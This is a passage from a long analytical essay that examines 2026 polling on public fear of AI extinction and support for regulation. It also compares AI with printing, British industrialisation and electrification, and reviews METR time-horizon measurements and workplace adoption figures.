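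The post compares these results with real campaigns. About 300 people attended the biggest protest so far by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is loose, because signing a petition is easier than marching through London. Arguments about extinction also seem to work better with some audiences. Three people at the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures.

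None of this shows that alarm makes people fatalistic, because low scores could equally come from people who find extinction unlikely or remote. The best hint of fatalism is in a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026 and reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In that poll, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues.

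Some of these voters may not care, but others may have thought extinction was centuries away, doubted that any politician could prevent it, or answered quickly without much conviction. People who had given up would have little reason to want new rules, yet most Americans support them. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 86 percent of Americans surveyed supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Alarm seems to leave many people willing to support action but unlikely to make it their top priority.

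### What Americans say, and how the question changes it

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. On the speed of AI development, 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

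Such figures depend partly on which answers people can choose. In February the Pew Research Center also offered "not sure", which 16 percent chose, while 63 percent chose "too quickly" and only 19 percent "at about the right pace", according to its chart *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Some people who tell AP-NORC that the pace is about right may have no firm opinion. When polls let people say they are equally excited and concerned, many do, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which reviews earlier surveys.

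Wording matters even more when the subject is extinction. The table compares the Quinnipiac and Argument results with one from late 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and one from March 2026, reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

| Who answered | What the pollsters asked | Share who said yes |
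|---|---|---|
| US adults, late 2024 | Whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race | 36% |
| US adults, March 2026 | Whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race | 41% |
| US voters, May and June 2026 | Whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| US adults, September 2026 | Whether they were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

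The June and September questions differed, so the answers are not evidence that fear almost tripled. People can be concerned about something because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible, and a system can threaten human survival without ending it. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance could reasonably answer no to the third question and yes to the fourth.

Public fear of AI grew in September 2026. That month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for companies to slow down. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge in public attention. YouGov polled Americans from 18 to 21 September and reported the results in *Many Americans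 expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). After a week of warnings, it also found that *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

These polls can't separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of Amodei's essay or the attack on Hugging Face. They also came too early to show much effect from Robinson's departure. Some opinions barely moved. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was no higher in AP-NORC's September poll than the 71 percent YouGov found in May 2026. Most people already thought AI was moving too fast before the resignations, so the September warnings had less room to change their answers.

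### Did the alarm of 2023 cause a backlash?

Amodei claims that alarmists provoked a political backlash in 2023 and 2024. If the public shared in that backlash, polls should show people turning against the warnings. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That July, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern in 2023 at 42 percent among liberals and 45 percent among conservatives. The 36 percent from late 2024 is lower than either, so concern may have dipped.

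But people may have lost interest after two years of using chatbots without a disaster. There is no sign of a lasting public backlash against the warnings. By September 2026 concern among liberals had risen to 61 percent, while among conservatives it was 44 percent, almost unchanged from the start.

Amodei's claim was mainly about politicians, and American policy did turn towards helping the industry. Other causes could explain that turn. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the technology lobby and the Trump administration's own views. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* mentions a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm co-founded by Andreessen. The claim would be much stronger if, for example, legislators who favoured regulation in 2023 had said they dropped it because the warnings were exaggerated. Without such evidence,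 Amodei's explanation is a guess about one of several possible causes.

The 2026 polls contain a better hint of a backlash, this time among Republicans. In YouGov's poll of late May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's poll of late September, the figures were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points. The two organisations worded their questions differently, which may account for part of the change. Republicans may also have been following Trump rather than reacting against the warnings. He opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

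Even so, the parties agreed on a good deal. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should make human control a high priority. In June the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had found negligible differences between the parties on regulation. The institute paired most policies with the strongest objection to them and tried several wordings of some questions. Voters preferred compulsory safeguards to both a ban and no regulation, and this moderate policy is evidently popular even with many people who have strong fears about AI.

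### Whom the extremes serve

Many critics suspect that warnings of extinction are a form of advertising. A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is immensely powerful, which may impress investors and make the company seem indispensable to governments.

The public appears to accept AI leaders' warnings without trusting the leaders themselves. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted the warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders. If the warnings are meant to win public goodwill, they are failing. They could still help companies raise money or sell AI to other businesses, which none of these polls measured.

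AI companies also don't act as if they share an interest in raising alarm. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group opposing the political fund aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, so AI companies are funding both sides of the argument over regulation. Some executives may well exaggerate the danger for profit. That wouldn't make their claims false, but it would be a reason to check them with people who have no financial stake in AI.

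Oldenburg and Papyshev also studied how each framing supports particular policies, comparing three texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harms to marginalised communities. MIRI argues for an international halt or strict controls because it fears for everyone's survival, while Andreessen wants to free "builders" from regulators because he has faith in growth. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when companies know how to make them.

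Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three kinds of story present AI's path as predetermined and so narrow the range of policies people consider. This fits Andreessen better than MIRI, whose call for governments to halt AI development would make little sense if it considered that development inevitable. One manifesto per group is also a small sample, and manifestos are written to be emphatic. The main problem is that a close reading can show that a story suits a policy, but not that anyone adopted the policy because of the story. People who already dislike regulation may prefer stories in which regulators are the villains.

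In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence, for signs of excessive faith in technology. The executives differed widely, but such faith generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT, and they often admitted a risk and then proposed more technology as the answer. He explicitly makes no claim about how these texts affect their audiences, because that would require a different kind of study.

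Fewer experiments have tested hopeful messages than alarming ones. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran the closest test of the claim about regulation in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental effects. The positive accounts made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation, and more supportive of subsidies for businesses and others that adopt AI-based technology.

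This result supports the complaint about utopian talk, but only for one subject and one kind of message. Saying that AI may help the environment is a much smaller claim than promising universal abundance. A larger promise might have a stronger effect, or people might not believe it. The result is also no reason to hide real benefits. If AI does less environmental damage than people feared, they should probably want fewer rules about it.

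### The case against softening a true warning

The research on messages gives campaigners a reason to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. People who think the danger of extinction is real can fairly reply that softening a true warning misleads the audience. People may listen more calmly to a message about jobs and children, but they may then support measures that address only those concerns.

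The same could happen with AI. Someone who has heard only about unemployment might support retraining programmes but see no reason for an international treaty. If she later learned that the campaigners had been worried about extinction all along, she might stop trusting them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction but want to use everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI's risks. That is honest if they care about those everyday harms and say openly that they also fear extinction, but it becomes manipulative if they hide that fear when it is what motivates them.

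Campaigners can give the whole warning about AI and still choose which risks to present first. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who registered their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moving on to the Hugging Face attack, and ending with future catastrophes. The test was small and had no control group, but this order gives listeners a real event to compare the catastrophes with, which Trippenbach and colleagues thought was missing in 2025.

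Honesty also limits what people raising the alarm can say. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction misleads people if she says only that AI will take their jobs, or if she says that everyone will die. An honest statement would give the 10 percent figure, though it may make a poor slogan. A moderate tone chosen for its effect on audiences can be as inaccurate as an exaggerated one.

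Campaigners who start with everyday harms also assume that the resulting laws will help against larger ones. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* states this as a hope, because rules on child safety or privacy can create systems for testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which regulators could also use for the most advanced AI. It calls that overlap "the least proven claim here". The claim has the same weakness as Lovely's argument from common causes, because a law that protects teenagers from chatbots may not help anyone control a very capable system.

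## How much printing, industrialisation and electricity changed, and how fast

History is a popular answer to fears about AI. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the usual reassurance that technology makes lives better, not worse. People who expect AI to impoverish workers cite the same centuries. Both sides tend to call past changes "huge" or "slow" without explaining in what respect, so it helps to separate four measures:

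- Depth is how much a technology changes output per worker and living standards.
- Breadth is how many kinds of work and areas of life it changes.
- Speed is how long it takes to get from first practical use to large effects.
- Reversibility is whether people can undo the change, or at least repair the damage, if it goes badly.

A technology can score high on one measure and low on another. Nuclear weapons have few uses and did little to raise farm or factory output. But they destroyed two cities less than a month after the first test, and nobody could undo a large nuclear war.

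### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had established presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two thirds, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011). Our World in Data quotes an estimate from *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) that Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the fourteenth century.

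AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates from their estimates that output doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. Annual growth rose from roughly 0.7 to 1.6 percent, which transformed the book trade but would be slow for a modern industry. The true change could be larger or smaller, because the manuscript figures depend on many corrections for missing evidence.

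Any effect of printing on living standards is much harder to find. Dittmar notes that economists have found none in data on the productivity or income of whole economies. One of them, Gregory Clark, thinks the effect was too small to measure because books made up so little of the economy. Dittmar therefore compared cities. Those with a press by 1500 had grown no faster than similar cities between 1400 and 1500, but they grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600.

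VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*, Dittmar's own summary, puts these cities' growth advantage at 21 percentage points over the century, when the average city grew by 30 percent. They therefore didn't end up 60 percent larger. The advantage was about 0.2 percent a year, so hardly anyone living there could have noticed it.

Printers might have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway, so Dittmar also looked at each city's distance from Mainz. In 1450 only a few men in Mainz knew how the technology worked, and printers gradually carried that knowledge outwards, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses earlier. Distance from Mainz predicted city growth only after printing began, and printing is the most likely reason. The Reformation also spread from Germany and might have affected growth, but the link between presses and growth remains when Dittmar allows for Protestantism.

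Most of the gains were in ports. Presses produced arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals that taught traders to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts. Cities away from the sea gained a modest and statistically insignificant advantage from presses. Cheap print seems to have helped where people already had a profitable use for it. City growth is an imperfect measure of prosperity, since a city with a press may have drawn people away from other towns. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18 percent of city growth in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that presses didn't slow growth elsewhere.

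Historians who call printing a revolution usually mean that it changed ideas, rather than incomes. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print gave scholars many identical, lasting copies to work from. An astronomer could compare several tables of planetary positions at one desk, write to a colleague about an error on a particular page, and expect the next edition to correct it. She also thought print helped turn Martin Luther's protest into a movement the Church couldn't contain.

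Adrian Johns, one of Eisenstein's best-known critics, replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were not inherently reliable. Printers pirated one another's work and introduced errors, and readers came to trust print only because printers, booksellers and scholars spent generations developing ways to police it. If Johns is right, printing still contributed to modern science, but more slowly than Eisenstein's account implies and only with much help from institutions.

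Dittmar and Seabold find that cities whose presses printed Protestant works were more likely to change their institutions. But the Reformation also led to wars, and Dittmar partly blames those wars for the slow growth of printing cities in Germany and the Netherlands. He connects the wars to printing, which had helped spread the ideas people were fighting over. Printing was also hard to reverse, because even if a bishop burned every copy of a book in his own city, a printer in another city could set the text again.

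### Industrialisation in Britain

The early industrial revolution was remarkably slow. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives these figures for Britain, with 1770 set at 100:

| Year | Output per worker | What a worker's earnings could buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 |

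In the first fifty years of industrialisation, output per worker grew by only about 0.3 percent a year, despite famous inventions. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but before 1830 steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and engineers took decades to develop efficient high-pressure ones. Industrialisation was also concentrated in a few industries, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 percent of workers.

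Crafts still thinks the small rise in pay was a good result, because the population was growing so fast. In the older economy, wages held steady only if the population grew by less than about 0.5 percent a year. Between 1770 and 1820 it grew by 1.13 percent a year, which made it about 35 percent larger than the older economy could have supported without wages falling. Each extra 1 percent of people used to cut wages by about 0.7 percent, so wages should have fallen by about a quarter, but they rose by 12 percent.

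This began the break with all earlier living standards. Pay had risen before, most famously after the Black Death killed between 30 and 50 percent of England's people, but it rose because workers had become scarce. In the nineteenth century pay and population rose together. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose 123 percent between 1840 and 1900. Printing brought no change of comparable depth.

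Wages lagged behind output at first. Allen finds that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. He calls this gap "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In Allen's model, new machinery raises the demand for capital, so profits rise first. He estimates that the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Owners save and invest much of their profit, which gives each worker more equipment, and once investment has caught up with the technology, wages rise along with output.

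Crafts, using newer estimates of national output, finds a smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 percent and the buying power of earnings by 27 percent. He also denies that owners gained at workers' expense. Suppose a weaver's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. If he spends most of his pay on bread, he is hardly better off, but his employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him. Workers could therefore keep their share of national income even though the buying power of their wages grew slowly. Crafts puts that share at 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 percent. Profits took a growing share, but in Crafts's figures the increase came out of landowners' share.

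Crafts has the better argument about shares, because he adjusts wages and output with the same price index. But people live on what their wages can buy, and both find that this buying power lagged behind output. The lag isn't certain, because Crafts mentions two other wage series in which buying power rose by 35 and 47 percent between 1780 and 1840, about as much as output or more, though he sees no good reason to prefer them.

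The disagreement affects what anyone can infer about AI. If Allen is right, industrialisation is a precedent for a technology enriching owners for decades before it helps workers. If Crafts is right, the early industrial economy had few gains for anyone to share, and people who want a historical example of rapid labour-saving progress hurting workers "must look elsewhere". But in that case, the period also gives no evidence that workers would do well if AI replaced labour quickly.

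Averages also don't show what happened to particular trades. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which increased demand for weavers. According to Crafts, handloom weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then factories installed power looms, each of which could produce as much as 10 to 20 handweavers, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. By 1830 pay was back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

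The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that it could make workers worse off. Parliament took longer to respond, passing a Factory Act with inspections to restrict child labour in 1833 and repealing the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive, in the 1840s.

Britain could not have gone back to its old economy without great suffering, because it now had far more people than that economy could support at the same wages. But people could still change the rules of the new economy, though most of those changes came too late to help the weavers.

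### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

Electric power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. Yet by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain a puzzle of his own time, which the economist Robert Solow had summed up as "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David pointed out that people in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

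The delay makes sense once one looks at how factories used power. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces the change, which went roughly like this:

1. In a steam factory, one large engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. As the History News Network describes, owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them.
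2. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with one large motor. They kept the shafts, the belts and the building, so the work went on much as before.
3. Others installed several motors, each driving a group of machines through a shorter shaft. This wasted less power, because one group could stop while the others ran.
4. Finally, owners put a separate motor on each machine. They no longer needed the overhead shafts, so they could build lighter factories on one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work.

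Most of the gain came at the end, because power was a small part of a factory's costs. Suppose a machine part costs $100 to make, of which $5 goes on power, $45 on wages and $50 on everything else. Replacing the steam engine with a motor that cuts the power bill by a fifth saves $1. If a new layout lets the same workers make 25 percent more parts, the wages for each part fall to $36, which saves $9. Devine likewise concludes that the energy electricity saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from their workers and equipment.

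Owners still had good reasons to wait. Suppose a new electric factory costs $200,000 and saves $10,000 a year. That is a 5 percent return, so an owner who has to borrow at 6 percent should keep his old steam factory as long as it works. But an owner who needs a new building anyway might pay only $20,000 extra for the electric design and recover it in two years. Electrification therefore depended partly on how fast old factories wore out, as well as on how good the motors were.

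By 1929 electric motors provided 78 percent of the power for American factory machinery, according to Devine. Manufacturing productivity growth was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade. Buteau reports in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that David compared industries and found that productivity growth tended to increase more in those that installed more motors. This supports David's explanation but doesn't prove it, since well-run industries may have bought more motors and also improved in other ways.

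Electricity also had far broader effects than printing or early steam, reaching homes as well as factories. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, illustrates the pace of change with two invented lives. Thomas, born in rural Georgia in 1865, grows up with mules and a mother who cooks over an open fire, and dies in 1945 in a world of electric light, cars and air travel. Mary, born in 1945, sees the internet arrive, but lives all her life with cars, airlines, offices and mass media. By contrast, an English labourer born in 1760 could have dug ditches all his working life until he died in 1820. Electricity was only one cause of the changes in Thomas's life, alongside engines, plumbing and two world wars, but the example shows how much more change an ordinary person could notice by Thomas's time.

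A factory owner who disliked his electric motors could go back to steam, but a city could not give up electricity once its trams, lifts and hospitals depended on it. Mistakes were easier to correct, because a fire caused by bad wiring did local damage and electricians could wire the next building better.

Other technologies need not take forty years to raise productivity. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) points out that computers raised productivity much sooner than steam had, and infers that societies have got better at using new technologies. David himself warned that the analogy between dynamos and computers had limits. His study gives good reason to expect delay where people have to rebuild organisations around a technology, as with AI in hospitals, but much less reason to expect it elsewhere.

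### The reference-class problem

Forecasters who predict from past cases have to decide which cases count, which is called the reference-class problem. For example, smokers tend to die early and marathon runners tend to live long, so the estimated life expectancy of a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons depends on which group the forecaster uses. An insurer can partly solve this by finding thousands of people who both smoke and run, but nobody can find thousands of past technologies that resemble AI in every important way.

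Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend on which past technologies it is compared with. Suppose that without AI, output per worker would grow by 2 percent a year. A forecaster who groups AI with general-purpose technologies might use steam as a guide and add the 0.4 percentage points a year that steam contributed at its height. After thirty years, output per worker would be about twice what it is now, instead of 1.8 times.

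Another forecaster might use Crafts's figures for the same country and century but compare AI with the rise of industry itself, which changed the growth rate of the whole economy. Growth in British output per worker nearly tripled, from 0.31 percent a year in 1800–1830 to 0.92 percent in 1830–1860. If AI also tripled growth, from 2 to 6 percent a year, output per worker would be almost six times as high after thirty years.

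A third might group AI with nuclear weapons. Average growth would matter much less than the worst possible outcome and whether governments could prevent it. None of the figures for steam or electricity helps assess that risk, because no factory accident could have killed everyone.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology for its dangers, with the industrial revolution for its effects on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how it spreads. Using different comparisons is sensible, because the best guide to how quickly accountants will adopt AI may not be the best guide to how badly it could go wrong. But Makrehchi also infers that AI's typical effects will be governable because societies eventually absorbed every earlier disruption. Here he assumes, like Jerry Kaplan, that AI belongs in the same class as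 the earlier technologies.

The period studied matters as well as the technology chosen for comparison. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that forecasts of AI's long-run effects depend heavily on beliefs about history, including how far ahead to look and what shape progress takes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but thinks each one builds on the last, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A study of steam engines alone would therefore show a plateau, even if the longer trend was accelerating.

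Such curves misled the historian Henry Adams in the early 1900s. He noticed that coal output doubled at regular intervals, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His mistake doesn't refute Kurzweil, but it shows that a smooth curve proves little unless someone can explain why it will continue.

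The best way to choose between classes is to ask what caused the earlier result and whether that cause is present now. Factories took forty years to benefit from electric motors because owners had to replace buildings and reorganise work. A forecaster who argues from this that AI's benefits will also come slowly needs to name the equivalent obstacle for AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor try to do. This doesn't always settle the choice, because people also disagree about causes, but causes are more useful to investigate than whether AI is "like" electricity.

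### Two readings of the same history

The reassuring reading focuses on long-term effects. Machines took over spinning, weaving and much of farming, yet they didn't leave most people without work. Crafts reports that the number of lower-middle-class families in Britain rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, as new kinds of job appeared. Real wages more than doubled in the sixty years to 1900. The changes were slow enough for people to pass laws and build institutions in response. On this reading Schlott is right, and stopping the power loom to save the weavers would have kept later generations poor.

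The worrying reading of this history is that decades of hardship are a normal part of technological progress, and that the eventual gains depended partly on laws that employers could have blocked. A weaver born in 1780 would have been 25 when his pay peaked and 50 when it had fallen by almost three quarters. Wages in general began their long rise after he turned 60, if he lived that long, so technology made lives better over the century without improving his.

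Kishtainy describes both patterns, and they are compatible. Which is the better guide to AI depends a good deal on why wages eventually caught up. In Allen's account, owners invested their profits in more machines, which needed workers. Kishtainy adds that new technology created jobs, such as engineer and telephone operator, with tasks that people did better than machines. Both explanations depend on employers still needing human labour.

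The economist Anton Korinek, whom Knowable Magazine interviewed, thinks that assumption could fail with AGI, because AGI could do the new mental tasks too. Investing profits in more AI would then add artificial workers instead of raising demand for human ones. Until AGI arrives, the nineteenth century is a reasonable guide to wages, and it supports both the hope that workers will eventually gain and the fear that they will wait a long time. After that, wages might never catch up, and people would need some other way to get a share of what the machines produced.

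## How AI compares in size and speed so far

By late 2026 AI's abilities were growing very fast and its use at work fairly fast, but its effect on the whole economy was still hard to see. Much of the argument about whether AI is outpacing steam and electricity comes from confusing ability, use and economic effect. A very capable model may have few users, and millions of people may use a model without producing much more. Depth, breadth and speed therefore have to be judged separately for what AI can do, how much people use it, and what their use changes.

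### What AI can do

METR measures AI's abilities by how long tasks take people. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, records their times, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

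*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In March 2025 the limit was about one hour. This task length, or time horizon, now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year (METR, 2026).

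In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had already scored about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too low.

The exact number of hours is uncertain. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve.

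Each tenfold increase in task length may not add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. The growth since March 2025 has all been above 30 minutes, where this problem mostly disappears.

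A more serious doubt is about METR's choice of tasks. Companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at practice tasks. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to other areas.

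In its update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who co-wrote the normal technology thesis, said this didn't surprise him. But METR now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

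Figures from inside AI companies suggest that AI can handle much longer tasks in tests than in ordinary work. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own employees give to AI. Faisal reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, Naam calculates AI can handle real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer respectively, which works out at roughly nine and six hours.

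Part of that gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's human testers start with no knowledge of the project, like a new contractor. An employee who has worked on a program for years might fix in 15 minutes something that would take the contractor all morning. Naam is still right that a week-long horizon doesn't mean an AI can do half of what an office worker does in a week. METR gives the same warning. Its tasks have clear instructions and clear measures of success, which most jobs lack.

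### How many people use it

In August 2026, between one in six and just over half of American employees used AI at work, depending on how often someone must use it to count as a user. The polling company Gallup asks people how often they use it, and the table compares its 2025 results (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) with its newest ones (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*).

| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | Relative increase |
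|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% | 39% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% | 60% |

The top row counts someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up two letters last year the same as a programmer who hands most of her code to an agent. It shows how many people have access to AI and have tried it. *How Americans are using AI at work* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports that this share grew quickly at first, from 21 percent in 2023, but it can't keep growing quickly once most people willing to try AI have done so. Daily use is a better sign that AI has become part of the job. It is much lower but growing faster, so people can cite Gallup to argue either that adoption is levelling off or that it is taking off.

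A third measure is the share of businesses that use AI. A quarter of American businesses do, including over 60 percent of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share of businesses using AI can be far below the share of workers using it because most businesses are small. If a town has nine shops with 5 workers each and a hospital with 155, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10 percent of employers use it but 78 percent of workers have an employer that does. Some employees also use chatbots without their employers' knowledge.

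AI already has a wider range of uses than steam had for most of the nineteenth century. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by four economists, found workers using AI in many occupations and tasks. In most of these, though, fewer than half of workers used it, a pattern the paper calls "widespread but shallow". People doing very similar work often differ in whether they use AI, so the technology's limits can't be the only reason more people don't use it. Daily use also varies by industry, from 44 percent in technology to between 8 and 17 percent in seven of the ten industries that Gallup tracks.

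### Whether people are adopting AI faster than earlier technologies

Amodei says that businesses are adopting AI much faster than any previous technology. The best-known evidence for such claims comes from earlier work by three of the same economists, Bick, Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 40 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only about 20 percent three years after IBM launched its first.

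Narayanan and Kapoor object in "AI as Normal Technology" that access to AI doesn't mean people's work has changed. In the early 1980s a family had to spend thousands of dollars on a computer, and those who did tended to use it, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. The 2024 survey also implied that workers were using generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. A fair comparison would count hours of use or the share of work that AI does. Historians use this kind of measure for electrification when they say that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations.

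In a Northeastern University survey, *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) questioned 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least one hour a week, including 9 percent who said it saved them eight hours or more. Based on the lowest figure in each group, 100 workers save at least 9 × 8 + 24 × 1 = 96 hours a week in total. That is about an hour each, or 2.4 percent of a 40-hour week.

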